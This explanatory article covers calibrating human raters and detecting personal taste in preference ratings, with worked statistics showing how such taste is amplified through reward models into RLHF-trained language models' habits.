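Organisers of essay exams have long used calibration to bring raters closer to a common standard. Raters first study anchor texts, which come with agreed scores and the reasons for them. They then score practice texts alone and discuss the differences. During the real scoring, the organisers mix in texts with known scores to check whether any rater's standard has shifted.

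The most useful anchors for separating quality from taste are good on one criterion and poor on another, such as a graceful edit that reverses a claim or a clumsy explanation that gets everything right. If every anchor were good or bad throughout, raters could match the agreed scores by following their overall impression. It also helps to include a pair with the same content in bullets and in prose, with a brief that makes both equally acceptable. During practice, raters should write down their reasons before the discussion, so that they don't just adopt the most confident person's view.

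Training seems to make raters more consistent without making them equally strict. In *Using FACETS to model rater training effects*, Cushing Weigle (1998) studied eight experienced and eight inexperienced raters of essays for an English placement test. They scored overlapping sets from a pool of 60 essays before and after training. Before training, the inexperienced raters tended to be stricter and less consistent. Afterwards, the two groups were closer and most raters became more consistent, but significant differences in strictness remained. Some of the improvement may have come from practice alone.

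Eckes cites research in which differences in strictness persisted within groups of raters over three years. A consistently strict rater is less of a problem than an erratic one, because the project team can adjust for strictness when analysing the scores. The team still needs to check whether a rater's strictness changes. If one rater's average on the hidden anchors rises by half a point while everyone else's stays the same, that rater has probably become more lenient.

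### A form for an editing task

A parent writes, "Please correct the spelling and grammar in this reference for our childminder, but leave my wording alone." The reference is for another parent deciding whether to hire the childminder. The model may correct only errors in spelling, grammar and punctuation. An edit fails if it changes any claim, including how strongly the writer recommends her.

Professional editors fill in the form. They see the brief and the original first, then two edits labelled P and Q in random order, with the differences highlighted.

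| Step | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before you see the edits, which words in the original contain errors? | Mark each error and name the rule it breaks |
| 2 | What kind of change is each one in the first edit? | Required, permitted, preferential or harmful; give a reason, and for a harmful change, quote both versions |
| 3 | Which errors remain? | Mark each one, or "none" |
| 4 | Read both texts in full. Does the edit change a claim, or the strength of the recommendation, in a way you haven't marked? | "No", or quote both versions |
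| 5 | Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other edit | As above |
| 6 | Which edit carries out the request better? | P much better, P slightly better, equally good, equally bad, Q slightly better, Q much better |
| 7 | What decided it? | Quote the words; for a tie, explain in one sentence |
| 8 | Forget the request. Which edit do you like more? | P, Q, no preference |
| 9 | Do you think you know who or what made either edit? | "No", or your guess and how sure you are |

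### A form for an explanation

Someone writes, "I'm about to insure my first car. What does 'excess' mean?" The reader knows no insurance terms and wants to compare policies. The request doesn't specify a length or format. An explanation fails if it would lead the reader to misjudge how much they would have to pay after an accident.

People who know car insurance check the facts in Part A of the form, and people who have never bought it judge the writing in Part B. Neither group sees the other's answers.

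| Step | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Which claims are false or misleading? | Quote each one and give a source for the correction, or "none" |
| A2 | What does the reader need that is missing? | Name it and say where it belongs, or "nothing" |
| A3 | Would any of these faults make the reader misjudge what they would pay? | "No", or explain how |
| B1 | After reading the first explanation: your excess is £250 and the insurer accepts your claim for a £900 repair. How much does the insurer pay? | An amount, or "I can't tell" |
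| B2 | How good are the clarity, structure, audience fit and concision? (The order varies.) | Poor, adequate or good for each; below "good", quote the words or name what is missing, and say how it affected you |
| B3 | Repeat B2 for the other explanation | As above |
| B4 | Which explanation would be more useful for comparing policies? | The same six answers as in the editing form |
| B5 | What decided it? | Quote the words; for a tie, explain in one sentence |
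| B6 | Forget the request. Which explanation do you like more? | P, Q, no preference |
| B7 | Do you think you know who or what wrote either explanation? | "No", or your guess and how sure you are |

The right answer to B1 is £650. Raters answer B1 only once to keep it a fair test. If only one explanation fails at A3, the other wins even if every rater in Part B preferred the one that failed, because they couldn't have known it was wrong.

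## Finding taste in the ratings

Even a well-designed form lets some taste through, so a project should also look for taste in the completed ratings. It can compare agreement across criteria and raters, repeat some items, add pairs that differ only in style, or fit a statistical model of each rater's choices. These checks are listed in order of how much work they take. The first uses only ratings the project already has, while the last needs many judgements from each rater and someone who can fit the model.

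### Agreement by criterion and by rater

The project first calculates rater agreement separately for each criterion, using a measure such as kappa. It then compares each rater's answers with those of the other raters on the same texts. Different causes of disagreement tend to produce different patterns in these results.

| Pattern | Most likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| One rater often disagrees with the others on everything, even on whether a price is in pounds | Carelessness or misread instructions | Time spent on each text, and answers on texts with known scores |
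| All the raters disagree on one criterion | A vague criterion | The guideline for that criterion |
| All the raters disagree on certain requests | A vague task | The brief for those requests |
| One rater agrees with the others on facts but not on structure, and usually favours texts with headings | Taste | Pairs that differ only in headings |
| Two groups of raters agree internally but not with each other | Different tastes, or different ideas about the reader | The reasons each group gives |

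A rater's disagreements with the majority can suggest a taste for headings, but they are easy to misread. Suppose a rater disagrees with the majority on 50 pairs and chooses the text with more headings in 38 of them. If the majority chooses the text with more headings about half the time, random slips would split roughly 25 to 25, so 38 is strong evidence of a lean towards headings. But if the majority usually chooses the text with fewer headings, most random slips will favour headings too, so 38 is weaker evidence. The comparison also can't show whether the rater likes headings or the others dislike them.

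Lower agreement on a criterion does not necessarily mean that it is more a matter of taste. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) analysed scores that 15 trained raters gave to summaries of news articles. On the 371 summaries with at least two raters, weighted kappa was 0.50 for factual accuracy, 0.48 for coverage and 0.31 for coherence. The lower kappa for coherence may partly reflect how little the scores varied. Most raters gave the top score of 7 very often, especially for accuracy and coherence, and kappa tends to be low when scores hardly vary. Accuracy and coverage had almost the same kappa, even though raters gave identical scores much more often for accuracy.

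Like any measure of agreement, this check also misses a taste that all the raters share.

### Repeated items

A project can show each rater some pairs a second time, preferably a week or more later and with the two texts swapped. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) had human raters compare 15 pairs of outputs for each of 25 requests, plus the same 15 pairs in the opposite order. Swapping the texts exposes raters who always click on the left-hand one, because they contradict themselves on every repeated pair instead of looking perfectly consistent.

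Some repeated answers will match by luck. If a rater has a settled view on a share $s$ of pairs and guesses on the rest, the share of matching answers is:

$$c = s + \frac{1-s}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = 2c - 1$$

A rater who gives the same answer on 40 of 50 repeated pairs therefore has a settled view on about 60% of them, not 80%. The 95% interval for the 80% agreement rate runs from 67% to 89%, which puts the settled share between 34% and 78%. Fifty repeats are enough to identify someone who is mostly guessing, but not to rank one careful rater above another.

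Repeat ratings are most useful alongside the comparison with other raters. Someone who disagrees with the others and with their own earlier answers is probably careless or has no real view. Someone who disagrees with the others but gives the same answers each time may have a different taste, or may be right when everyone else is wrong.

The project should repeat some pairs in which one text is plainly better, because even careful raters will waver when two texts are equally good. A rater who recognises a pair may also repeat the first answer to seem consistent, so high consistency is weaker evidence than low consistency.

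### Probe pairs

A project can test for a particular taste with probe pairs, which have the same content in two styles. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) built such pairs to test preference models. A language model rewrote each response to strengthen one feature, such as jargon, while keeping others, such as length, about the same. The paper then measured how often a preference model favoured the rewritten version. This measure, which the paper called the skew rate, also works for people.

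Suppose the feature is bullet points. Someone takes 200 answers in prose, has a model turn each into bullets, and checks that the bulleted version makes the same claims and keeps connections such as "but" and "so". They then mix these pairs in with ordinary ones so that raters don't notice the test.

If a rater chooses the bullets in 136 of the 200 pairs, or 68%, the 95% interval is approximately:

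$$0.68 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.68 \times 0.32}{200}} = 0.68 \pm 0.065$$

The interval around the 68% share is about 61–75%, which excludes 50%, so the leaning is unlikely to be due to chance. With 17 out of 25, the share would also be 68%, but the interval would be about 50–86%, too wide to rule out chance. A project that tests many raters should expect some false alarms, since about two in 40 raters with no leaning will appear to have one by chance.

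A real leaning toward bullets counts as taste only on pairs whose brief gives no reason to use them. On those pairs, the best answer is a tie if the form allows one, so the number of ties is also worth recording. The 68% would then apply only to pairs where the rater picked a winner.

In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), participants chose between variants of the same text, one of which contained more of the words that human feedback had probably taught language models to overuse. They picked that variant in 52.4% of about 4,000 choices. The overall preference was small, but answers varied more between participants than between texts, so the average may combine people who like such words with people who dislike them.

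Participants chose the variant with more of the overused words 54.5% of the time when it didn't include "nuanced", but only 46.6% of the time when it did. They may have recognised "nuanced" as typical of AI writing. A probe for a broad style can therefore hide opposite reactions to parts of that style, and it can't detect tastes that researchers didn't think to test.

### A model of each rater's choices

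Probe pairs test one feature at a time. A regression can estimate several from a rater's ordinary choices, which are cheaper to collect but harder to interpret. For one feature, such as length, the simplest version is:

$$\log\frac{P_r(A)}{P_r(B)} = (q_A - q_B) + w_r\,(x_A - x_B)$$

Here $P_r(A)$ is the chance that rater $r$ chooses text A, $q$ is a text's quality, $x$ is its length in hundreds of words, and $w_r$ is the weight the rater gives to length. The left-hand side is the log-odds of choosing A, which is zero when the rater is equally likely to choose either text.

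Suppose A and B are equally good and A is 100 words longer. A rater with a weight of 0.9 has log-odds of 0.9 of choosing A, which is a probability of $1/(1+e^{-0.9})$, or 71%. For a rater with a weight of −0.4, the probability is 40%. If B were better by 0.9, the first rater would be equally likely to choose either, because A's extra length would offset its worse writing.

The same equation applies to the rater who chose bullets in 68% of probe pairs. If the two versions are equally good, that rater's weight for bullets is log(0.68/0.32), or about 0.75.

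Estimating individual weights takes a lot of data. If texts in a pair typically differ by about 100 words, 50 choices give a 95% interval of at least ±0.55 around the weight, even when the quality of every text is known. That interval is too wide to distinguish a weight of −0.4 from zero. With 200 choices, it can shrink to about ±0.28, which is narrow enough.

*Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used an early version of this approach. It analysed choices by visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site where people send a request to two models and pick the better answer. GPT-4-Turbo scored the answers on nearly all of 29 properties, from clarity to humour, and a regression estimated how much each property mattered. All else equal, people chose the answer with fewer severe errors 63% of the time, but the one with fewer minor errors only 49% of the time. The study treated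 all visitors as one judge, so these estimates are averages and can't identify any one person's taste.

Style features also tend to occur together, which makes their separate weights unreliable. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed 137,113 votes between 116 models on compar:IA, a comparison site run by the French government. A difference of one standard deviation in bold type was associated with 19% higher odds of winning, which would raise an even chance to 54%. But the formatting features were strongly correlated, so voters who seem to like bold may instead like the headings or lists that come with it. Probe pairs that differ only in bold type would show whether voters like the bold itself.

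### Separating strictness from quality

When raters give scores, a project also has to allow for some being stricter than others. Many-facet Rasch models, which come from educational testing, estimate strictness separately from the quality of the texts. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies one to scores of summaries. In simpler notation, it is:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{score } c+1)}{P(\text{score } c)} = q - v_r - d_k - t_c$$

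The left-hand side is the log-odds that rater $r$ gives a summary a score of $c+1$ instead of $c$ on criterion $k$. These odds rise with the summary's quality $q$. They fall as the rater's severity $v_r$, the difficulty $d_k$ of scoring well on the criterion, and the difficulty $t_c$ of the step from $c$ to $c+1$ increase.

Suppose a summary has a quality of 1, the criterion and the step both have a difficulty of 0, and a rater is deciding between a 3 and a 4. A rater of average severity, 0, has a 73% chance of giving the 4. A strict rater with a severity of 1 has a 50% chance. The model estimates quality and severity together from many such scores.

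Separating taste from quality requires raters to score some of the same texts. If one group scores only texts that no other group sees, low scores could come from strict raters or poor texts. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend several raters per text, for example three to five, and links between the sets of texts that different raters score.

Their own version lets the steps between scores differ from rater to rater, so it can also detect someone who avoids both ends of the scale. Of the 15 raters, some were consistently lenient, others were fairly strict, and one kept to the middle more than the rest. A model called T5 had the highest raw average of any model for its summaries. After adjustment, two models trained with human feedback scored higher than both T5 and the summaries written by people.

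This new ranking is weak evidence about the models. The researchers fitted a separate Rasch model for each source of summaries because they couldn't estimate a joint one, so the scales may not share a zero point. The researchers describe the study as a proof of concept.

Severity alone doesn't reveal taste, however, because a rater who gives bulleted texts half a point too much and prose half a point too little may have average severity. To detect this, a project can add a term for each combination of rater and style. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) used such terms to test whether nine language models became stricter or more lenient about hateful comments depending on which group the comments targeted. Of the 126 terms, 82 differed significantly from zero. The same terms, with "bulleted" and "prose" in place of the target groups, would show whether a rater is more lenient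 towards one format.

According to *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026), common versions of these models assume that a rater's severity is constant across texts and unaffected by the order of rating, so they can't detect a rater who becomes stricter during the afternoon. If all the raters like bullets, the model's quality estimates for bulleted texts will include that preference.

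### What people rewarded in PRISM

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) is the fullest application so far. It uses PRISM, a public dataset in which crowdworkers first said how important it was to them that AI responses be factual, creative, safe and so on, then wrote their own requests. Up to four models answered each opening request, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 1,396 participants and 29,347 responses from 21 models.

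For each of seven attributes in the survey, the researchers chose a text proxy, a measurable feature that stands in for the attribute. They also measured five features that weren't in the survey, including length, formatting and refusal language. They then used a regression to compare answers to the same request, controlling for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared on the screen. The table shows the change in score associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in some of the features.

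| Feature | In the survey? | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Length | No | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the request | Yes, as a proxy for helpfulness | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | No | +1.93 |
| Coherence (not cut off or repetitive) | Yes, as a proxy for good writing | +1.58 |
| Cautious phrases | Yes, as a proxy for safety | +0.05 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | No | −2.14 |

Model identity and position alone explained 19.5% of the variation in scores between answers to the same request. This rose to 22.6% with the seven proxies added, and to 23.1% with the five other features, such as length and formatting, added instead. The other features therefore predicted scores at least as well as the proxies did.

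Some of the proxies are crude, so this doesn't mean that people care more about length than about accuracy. The proxy for factual and informative answers counts numbers and capitalised words, and it was almost unrelated to participants' judgments of how factual an answer was. Length was more closely related to those judgments, so participants may have favoured long answers because they seemed more informative, and sometimes were.

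Chen and colleagues found that participants' survey answers only weakly predicted how much they rewarded length. Which attributes a participant ranked above others didn't predict it. Absolute importance ratings predicted it somewhat, mainly because people who wanted answers to reflect their own values rewarded length less, which the researchers hadn't expected.

Concrete requests were more informative. The researchers searched participants' written feedback for requests for shorter or longer answers. People who asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight, and those who asked for longer ones gave it more. This also held when the researchers counted only requests from earlier conversations. The analysis was exploratory, and the search missed about four fifths of the requests, but the result suggests that a survey asking raters "Do you usually prefer shorter answers?"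 is likely to reveal more than one asking "How important is helpfulness?"

Participants' explanations also poorly reflected the features they rewarded. When they rated their reasons for choosing an answer, those ratings closely tracked how factual, creative or helpful they had found it, but barely tracked its length. A project that only asks raters for their reasons could easily miss a strong preference for long texts.

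People seemed to differ in how much they liked length. The average weight on length was 0.23 on a standardised scale, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.17 between participants. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of participants would prefer shorter answers, all else equal. But the researchers couldn't tell which participants those were. When they estimated each person's weights from two random halves of that person's conversations, the two sets of estimates were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.02. The median participant had only six conversations, and simulations showed that a correlation this low is expected with so little data.

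Personal information therefore did little to improve predictions. A model that ignored individual differences correctly predicted which of two answers a participant would score higher 65.8% of the time. Adding personal information raised this by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better general model raised it by 1.11. A paid rater who judges hundreds of pairs would give a project much more information about their taste.

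PRISM also dates from late 2023, when models were weaker, and it capped the length of responses. The median response had only 57 words, and about one in eight stopped mid-sentence. Another 50 words may complete a response that short but only pad one of 600 words. Participants also wrote their own requests, so their preference for longer responses partly reflected what the requester wanted. Raters paid to judge responses to other people's requests could not justify the same preference that way.

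### When style carries content

The central difficulty with all such regressions is that longer texts often contain more information. Raters who choose longer answers may like length, or they may have noticed that the shorter ones left out something the reader needed. In PRISM, participants gave length more weight when their own requests were longer. This fits the second explanation, since a detailed question often needs a detailed answer.

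Adding style features to a prediction model doesn't separate taste from quality, because a feature can predict people's choices without being a matter of taste. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) gave reward models four additional features of each response: its length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and how similar it was to the request. The models became better at predicting which response people preferred. But a rater who rejects an unnecessary refusal is judging quality.

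The problem is built into the equation for a rater's choices. If the project estimates quality from the same choices, it can add any number $c$ to the quality of a text for every 100 words and subtract $c$ from every rater's weight:

$$(q_A + c\,x_A) - (q_B + c\,x_B) + (w_r - c)(x_A - x_B) = (q_A - q_B) + w_r\,(x_A - x_B)$$

Ordinary choices can show that one rater prefers longer texts more strongly than another does, but not how much of their shared preference is taste. If every rater has a weight of 0.5 for length, the choices can be explained equally well by assuming that nobody cares about length and longer texts are correspondingly better, because both explanations make exactly the same predictions.

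Probe pairs help because both versions have the same content. When the brief gives no reason to prefer bullets or prose, the two versions are equal in quality, so any preference a rater shows between them is taste.

Length is harder to isolate. If one version makes the same claims in 100 more words, a rater who chooses the shorter version is applying the criterion of concision. A rater who consistently chooses the longer one probably likes length or takes it as a sign of effort. But this comparison tests only whether raters like padding, and most long answers also contain extra information.

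A better test for length is to keep the pair the same and change the brief. The bakery note from the discussion of concision had a 21-word version for an experienced baker and a 39-word version for a volunteer who had never made bread. A project could collect many such pairs and show them to raters under both briefs, several weeks apart. The results might look like this:

| | Chooses the longer text when the reader needs the detail | Chooses the longer text when the reader doesn't |
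|---|---|---|
| First rater | 90% | 80% |
| Second rater | 88% | 15% |
| Third rater | 45% | 10% |

The texts are identical in both columns, so only the brief can account for a systematic change in a rater's choices. The first rater mostly chooses the longer text whoever it is for, which is strong evidence of taste. The second follows the brief. The third responds to the brief but likes short texts enough to choose them even when the reader needs more explanation. A rater with no taste for length might still lean slightly towards longer texts, because explaining too little can do more harm than explaining too much.

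For ordinary pairs, a project can measure quality separately from the raters' choices. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) did this for answers to clinical cases, using a rubric that covered accuracy and harmlessness. The preferred answers were systematically longer, even when they didn't score higher on safety-critical quality. For a general writing task, someone who hasn't seen the raters' choices could list the facts each brief requires and count how many each text includes.

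Suppose a rater's weight for length is 0.9, and it falls to 0.3 once the regression includes the number of required facts in each text. Most of the rater's apparent preference for length came from useful content. The remaining 0.3 may be taste, or it may come from helpful examples and explanations that nobody counted. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French voting data, warns that style is hard to separate from genuine preference when requests are open-ended. Without a brief, nobody can list the facts that a text should have included.

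## How taste enters training labels

If a project doesn't correct its ratings for raters' personal taste, that taste passes into the preference labels and then into the language model. Training can also make it much stronger. Even if only a modest majority of raters prefer bullet points, the trained model can end up using them almost every time.

### From votes to rewards

A reward model gives each response a number, but raters record only which response they prefer. Developers usually connect the two with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring response A to response B is the logistic function of the difference between their rewards, $r_A$ and $r_B$:

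$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

When two responses have equal rewards, the predicted chance that a rater chooses either one is 50%. With a gap of 1, the chance that the rater chooses the response with the higher reward is 73%, and with a gap of 2 it is 88%. During training, the developer adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The regression for finding a rater's taste used the same function as the Bradley–Terry model, but with a separate weight for each rater. That model has no such weight, so anything most raters like raises the reward, just as better writing does.

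Suppose 70% of raters prefer bullets to prose when the content is the same. If the project trains on every individual vote, the gap that fits best is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 in favour of bullets. Many projects instead ask three raters and keep only the majority's choice. Bullets then win with this probability:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784$$

The labels now favour bullets 78% of the time, and the gap grows to 1.29. With five raters per pair, these figures would rise to 84% and 1.64, so a larger panel makes the problem worse.

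The extra reward for bullets can also make up for a fault. Suppose 70% of raters would choose an answer with a necessary warning over one in the same format without it. If raters prefer bullets to prose equally strongly and the two effects add up, a bulleted answer without the warning earns the same reward as a prose answer with it.

### From rewards to habits

The developer next trains the language model to write responses that earn high rewards. To stop it from drifting too far from the original model, the developer usually subtracts a penalty. The model's probabilities for each response, $\pi$, should then maximise:

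$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]$ is the average reward and $\pi_0$ is the original model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution multiplies the original probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. The odds of bullets against prose therefore change by a simple factor:

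$$\frac{\pi(\text{bullets})}{\pi(\text{prose})} = \frac{\pi_0(\text{bullets})}{\pi_0(\text{prose})} \times e^{(r_{\text{bullets}} - r_{\text{prose}})/\beta}$$

With a gap of 0.85 and a penalty of 0.2, the factor is about 69, so a model that used bullets half the time would come to use them about 99% of the time. The table shows the result for other penalties and for a smaller majority among the raters, assuming the project trains on individual votes.

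| Penalty, $\beta$ | Bullets if 55% of raters prefer them | Bullets if 70% of raters prefer them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 84% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 88% | Over 99.9% |

At a penalty of 1, a model that started at half and half reproduces the split among the raters. Any weaker penalty exaggerates it.

The 99% figure is the optimum for this training objective, and a real model may not reach it. The calculation assumes that the reward model has learned the gap exactly, that the gap is the same for every request, and that the two formats earn equal rewards in every other respect. It also assumes that training continues until the model reaches that optimum, whereas developers often stop earlier. The result also depends on the starting point, so a model that initially used bullets only 10% of the time would end at 88%. The strength of the penalty is relative to the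 scale of the rewards. If the developer doubled all the rewards, a penalty of 0.2 would be half as strong.

In theory, direct preference optimisation has the same best solution, so switching to it wouldn't remove the exaggeration.

### What happens to disputed pairs

A reward model could limit the effect of raters' personal tastes by giving similar rewards to two responses when raters disagree about them. Zhang and colleagues tested whether standard reward models do this. They trained Bradley–Terry models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, once with combined labels and once with every rater's vote, and tested them on about 500 new pairs from each dataset. For each pair, they calculated the probability that the model assigned to the response with the higher reward, which would be 50% if the rewards were equal.

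| Type of pair | MultiPref, combined labels | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, combined labels | HelpSteer2, all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed preference | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Agreed tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Disputed | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Strongly disputed | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |

A preference counted as agreed if no rater chose the response that the majority rejected. A pair counted as strongly disputed if each response had at least one rater who significantly preferred it.

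On MultiPref, the model trained on combined labels was slightly more confident about disputed pairs than about agreed ones. Its average confidence on disputed pairs was 79.8%, which is higher than any of them could justify, because each pair had four raters and at most three (75%) could be on the same side of a dispute.

Training on every vote made the model less decisive, as expected from the worked example, but about equally for both kinds of pair. It gave 66.3% on disputed pairs and 66.9% on agreed ones, so its rewards barely distinguished a response that divided the raters from one they all accepted. The HelpSteer2 models did slightly better, with a difference of 3 to 4 percentage points.

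Zhang and colleagues also checked whether a small gap in reward could identify pairs with strongly diverging preferences. They measured this with AUROC, here the chance that a randomly chosen disputed pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen agreed one. The standard reward models, including two large ones from other developers, scored between 0.40 and 0.49, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

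The reward models did recognise ties to some extent. This may be because, when two responses have similar length and layout, both raters and reward models have little reason to prefer one. But responses that divide raters often differ visibly, and a reward model that has learned to value the difference will strongly favour one of them.

Replacing human raters with a language model doesn't solve the problem. On MultiPref, a language model judge picked a winner in 73.8% of the pairs that human raters disagreed on and 73.1% of those they agreed on. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 57.3% and 64.6%. The judge's own preferences can also affect the labels. When a request was unclear, it gave responses that listed several possible answers an average of 8.48 out of 10 and those that asked for clarification 6.94, although some requesters would rather be asked.

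### What preference datasets reward

Researchers noticed the preference for length early. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* cites work by Singhal and colleagues, first released in 2023, which found that response length correlated with the labels in preference datasets. Later studies have examined many features at once.

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, had a language model mark which response in each pair showed more of a given trait, such as verbosity or confidence. They then compared these marks with people's choices. If the responses differ in a trait in a share $s$ of pairs, and people choose the one with more of it in a share $p$ of those, their measure of strength is:

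$$\text{strength} = s\,(2p - 1)$$

The table compares 10,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena with about 10,000 from MultiPref. Each value is the share of pairs in which people chose the response with more of the trait, minus the share in which they chose the other response. Both shares exclude pairs that people called a tie.

| Trait | Chatbot Arena visitors | MultiPref experts | MultiPref non-experts | GPT-4-Turbo on MultiPref |
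|---|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.16 | 0.30 to 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.17 | 0.22 to 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More concise | −0.09 | −0.27 to −0.26 | −0.32 to −0.31 | −0.32 |

All four groups favoured long, structured answers. Experts favoured them a little less than non-experts did, and GPT-4-Turbo favoured them most. Labels from a language model would therefore reflect much the same preferences as labels from people, slightly more strongly. The figures for Chatbot Arena and MultiPref aren't strictly comparable, because the requests and responses differ.

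In the third dataset, PRISM, Findeis and colleagues found similar preferences for verbosity, confidence and factual correctness. But PRISM's participants, whose conversations focused on controversial topics, also favoured more polite and less casual language.

A weak preference that applies to many pairs of responses can affect a dataset more than a strong one that applies to few. On Chatbot Arena, greater factual correctness had a strength of only 0.11, less than verbosity or formatting, but this doesn't show that visitors cared less about accuracy. For example, if responses differed in accuracy in 15% of pairs, and people chose the more accurate one 87% of the time, the strength would be 0.11. If responses differed in verbosity in 80% of pairs, and people chose the longer one 60% of the time, it would be 0.16.

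The marks also come from a language model. The results are only correlations, so they can't show which of several linked traits people wanted.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, didn't choose in advance which features of the responses to study. They computed an embedding of each response in a pair and subtracted one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks data down into a few active features, then described each difference using about four of 32 features. A language model put the features into words, and a regression that controlled for length estimated how much each one changed a response's chance of winning. The researchers left out requests with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems.

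On Chatbot Arena, headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points at equal length. Visitors' preference for formatting therefore can't be explained only by a preference for longer answers, although formatting may still have helped some of them find what they needed.

Preferences about tone differed between datasets. Informal language and slang raised a response's chance of being preferred by 7 points on Reddit, while a neutral, formal tone raised it by 9 points in PRISM. Movva and colleagues warn that mixing such datasets may train models on contradictory signals. A joke can suit one community and irritate another, but a reward model that is given only the request and the response may have no information about which community the label came from.

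Movva and colleagues also found that adding the request to the embeddings didn't improve predictions of which response people preferred. They suggest this is because a response often reveals the request. For example, an answer that begins "For a trip to Rome under $1000" makes most of the request clear. A more worrying possibility is that many choices had little to do with the request.

In April 2025, Chatbot Arena hosted an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the one released to the public. Findeis and colleagues compared the two versions' answers to the same requests. On a scale where 1 would mean that the Arena version showed more of a trait every time, it scored 0.97 for verbosity, 0.96 for bold and italics, and 0.95 for an enthusiastic tone.

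The Arena version was also worse at following the requested format, with a strength of −0.14. The comparison doesn't prove that training on visitors' votes caused the differences between the versions.

### When the reward model's taste isn't the raters'

A reward model can also favour features that people don't. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tested four reward models trained on the same 80,000 preference pairs, along with three commercial language models acting as judges. For each of five features, three people also judged each of 100 probe pairs like those described earlier.

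Averaged over all five features, the reward models' choices conflicted with the majority of people in 39.4% of pairs. Conflicts were least common for structured formatting, at about 15% of pairs, so that preference appears to be shared. For jargon and for vagueness, the models' choices conflicted with the majority in more than half of pairs.

The difference was especially large for length, which had a correlation of −0.09 with human preference labels but 0.67 with a strong reward model's preferences. The paper concludes that training magnifies small imbalances in the data, but magnification alone can't explain this result because it would have made the negative correlation stronger.

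At least two other explanations are possible. Longer responses in the training data may also have been more complete, and the reward model may have learned to reward length because it was easier to detect than completeness. Or the people who labelled the training data may have had different tastes from those who supplied the comparison labels. The conference version of *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* calls the connection between flaws in the data and the models' preferences "poorly understood". Higher scores for jargon from a project's reward model are therefore not enough to conclude that its raters prefer jargon.

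In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues examined five high-quality reward models, including the state of the art, and still found problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence. They also found biases towards the styles of particular language models. Such a bias could arise even if no rater liked the style. If one model wrote most of the best answers in the training data, a reward model could learn to use that model's style to predict which answers raters preferred.

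*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports strong biases towards lists, links, bold type and emojis among human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models.

### Overused words

Raters may also teach models to overuse certain words, but the evidence for this is weaker. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward found that raters preferred texts with more of the suspect words only slightly, 52.4% of the time. Training on that preference with the same penalty of 0.2 would turn an even split between texts with more and fewer of these words into 62% against 38%. Raters preferred such texts 54.5% of the time when they didn't include "nuanced", which would turn an even split into 71% against 29%.

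So even a small preference among raters could have a noticeable effect. But about 61% of raters would have to prefer a word to make the odds of using it ten times higher at that penalty. The experiment found no preference that strong on average, although some words may be much more popular than others.

The participants were also choosing in an experiment, not producing labels for a particular model. The result shows that people's choices could contribute to the overuse, but not that raters' choices caused it. Other parts of training can have similar effects. Findeis and colleagues cite OpenAI models that mentioned goblins excessively because of flawed personality training. A general preference for goblins probably doesn't explain that behavior.

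### What reward models miss in creative writing

If reward models learn the tastes in their training labels, they may do badly when other people judge by different standards. WritingPreferenceBench, the dataset in *Beyond Correctness*, is one way to test this. The table breaks down the results mentioned earlier, 52.7% for standard reward models and 81.8% for the best model that writes out its reasoning.

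| Reward model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Four standard models, average | 52.3% | 53.1% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B, with reasoning | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B, with reasoning | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, with reasoning | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The two smaller models are about the same size and both write out their reasoning, yet their English scores differ by 25 points, so written reasoning can't be the whole explanation. General-purpose language models used as judges averaged 53.9%, and those with extra reasoning did no better overall. OpenAI's o3, for example, chose the preferred English text 48.1% of the time.

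The average for the four standard models appears to include a copying error. One of the models, from a project on mathematical reasoning, has published English results identical to another's in seven of eight genres. Leaving out one of the two sets of results raises the average only to 53.5%, so the main finding doesn't depend on including both.

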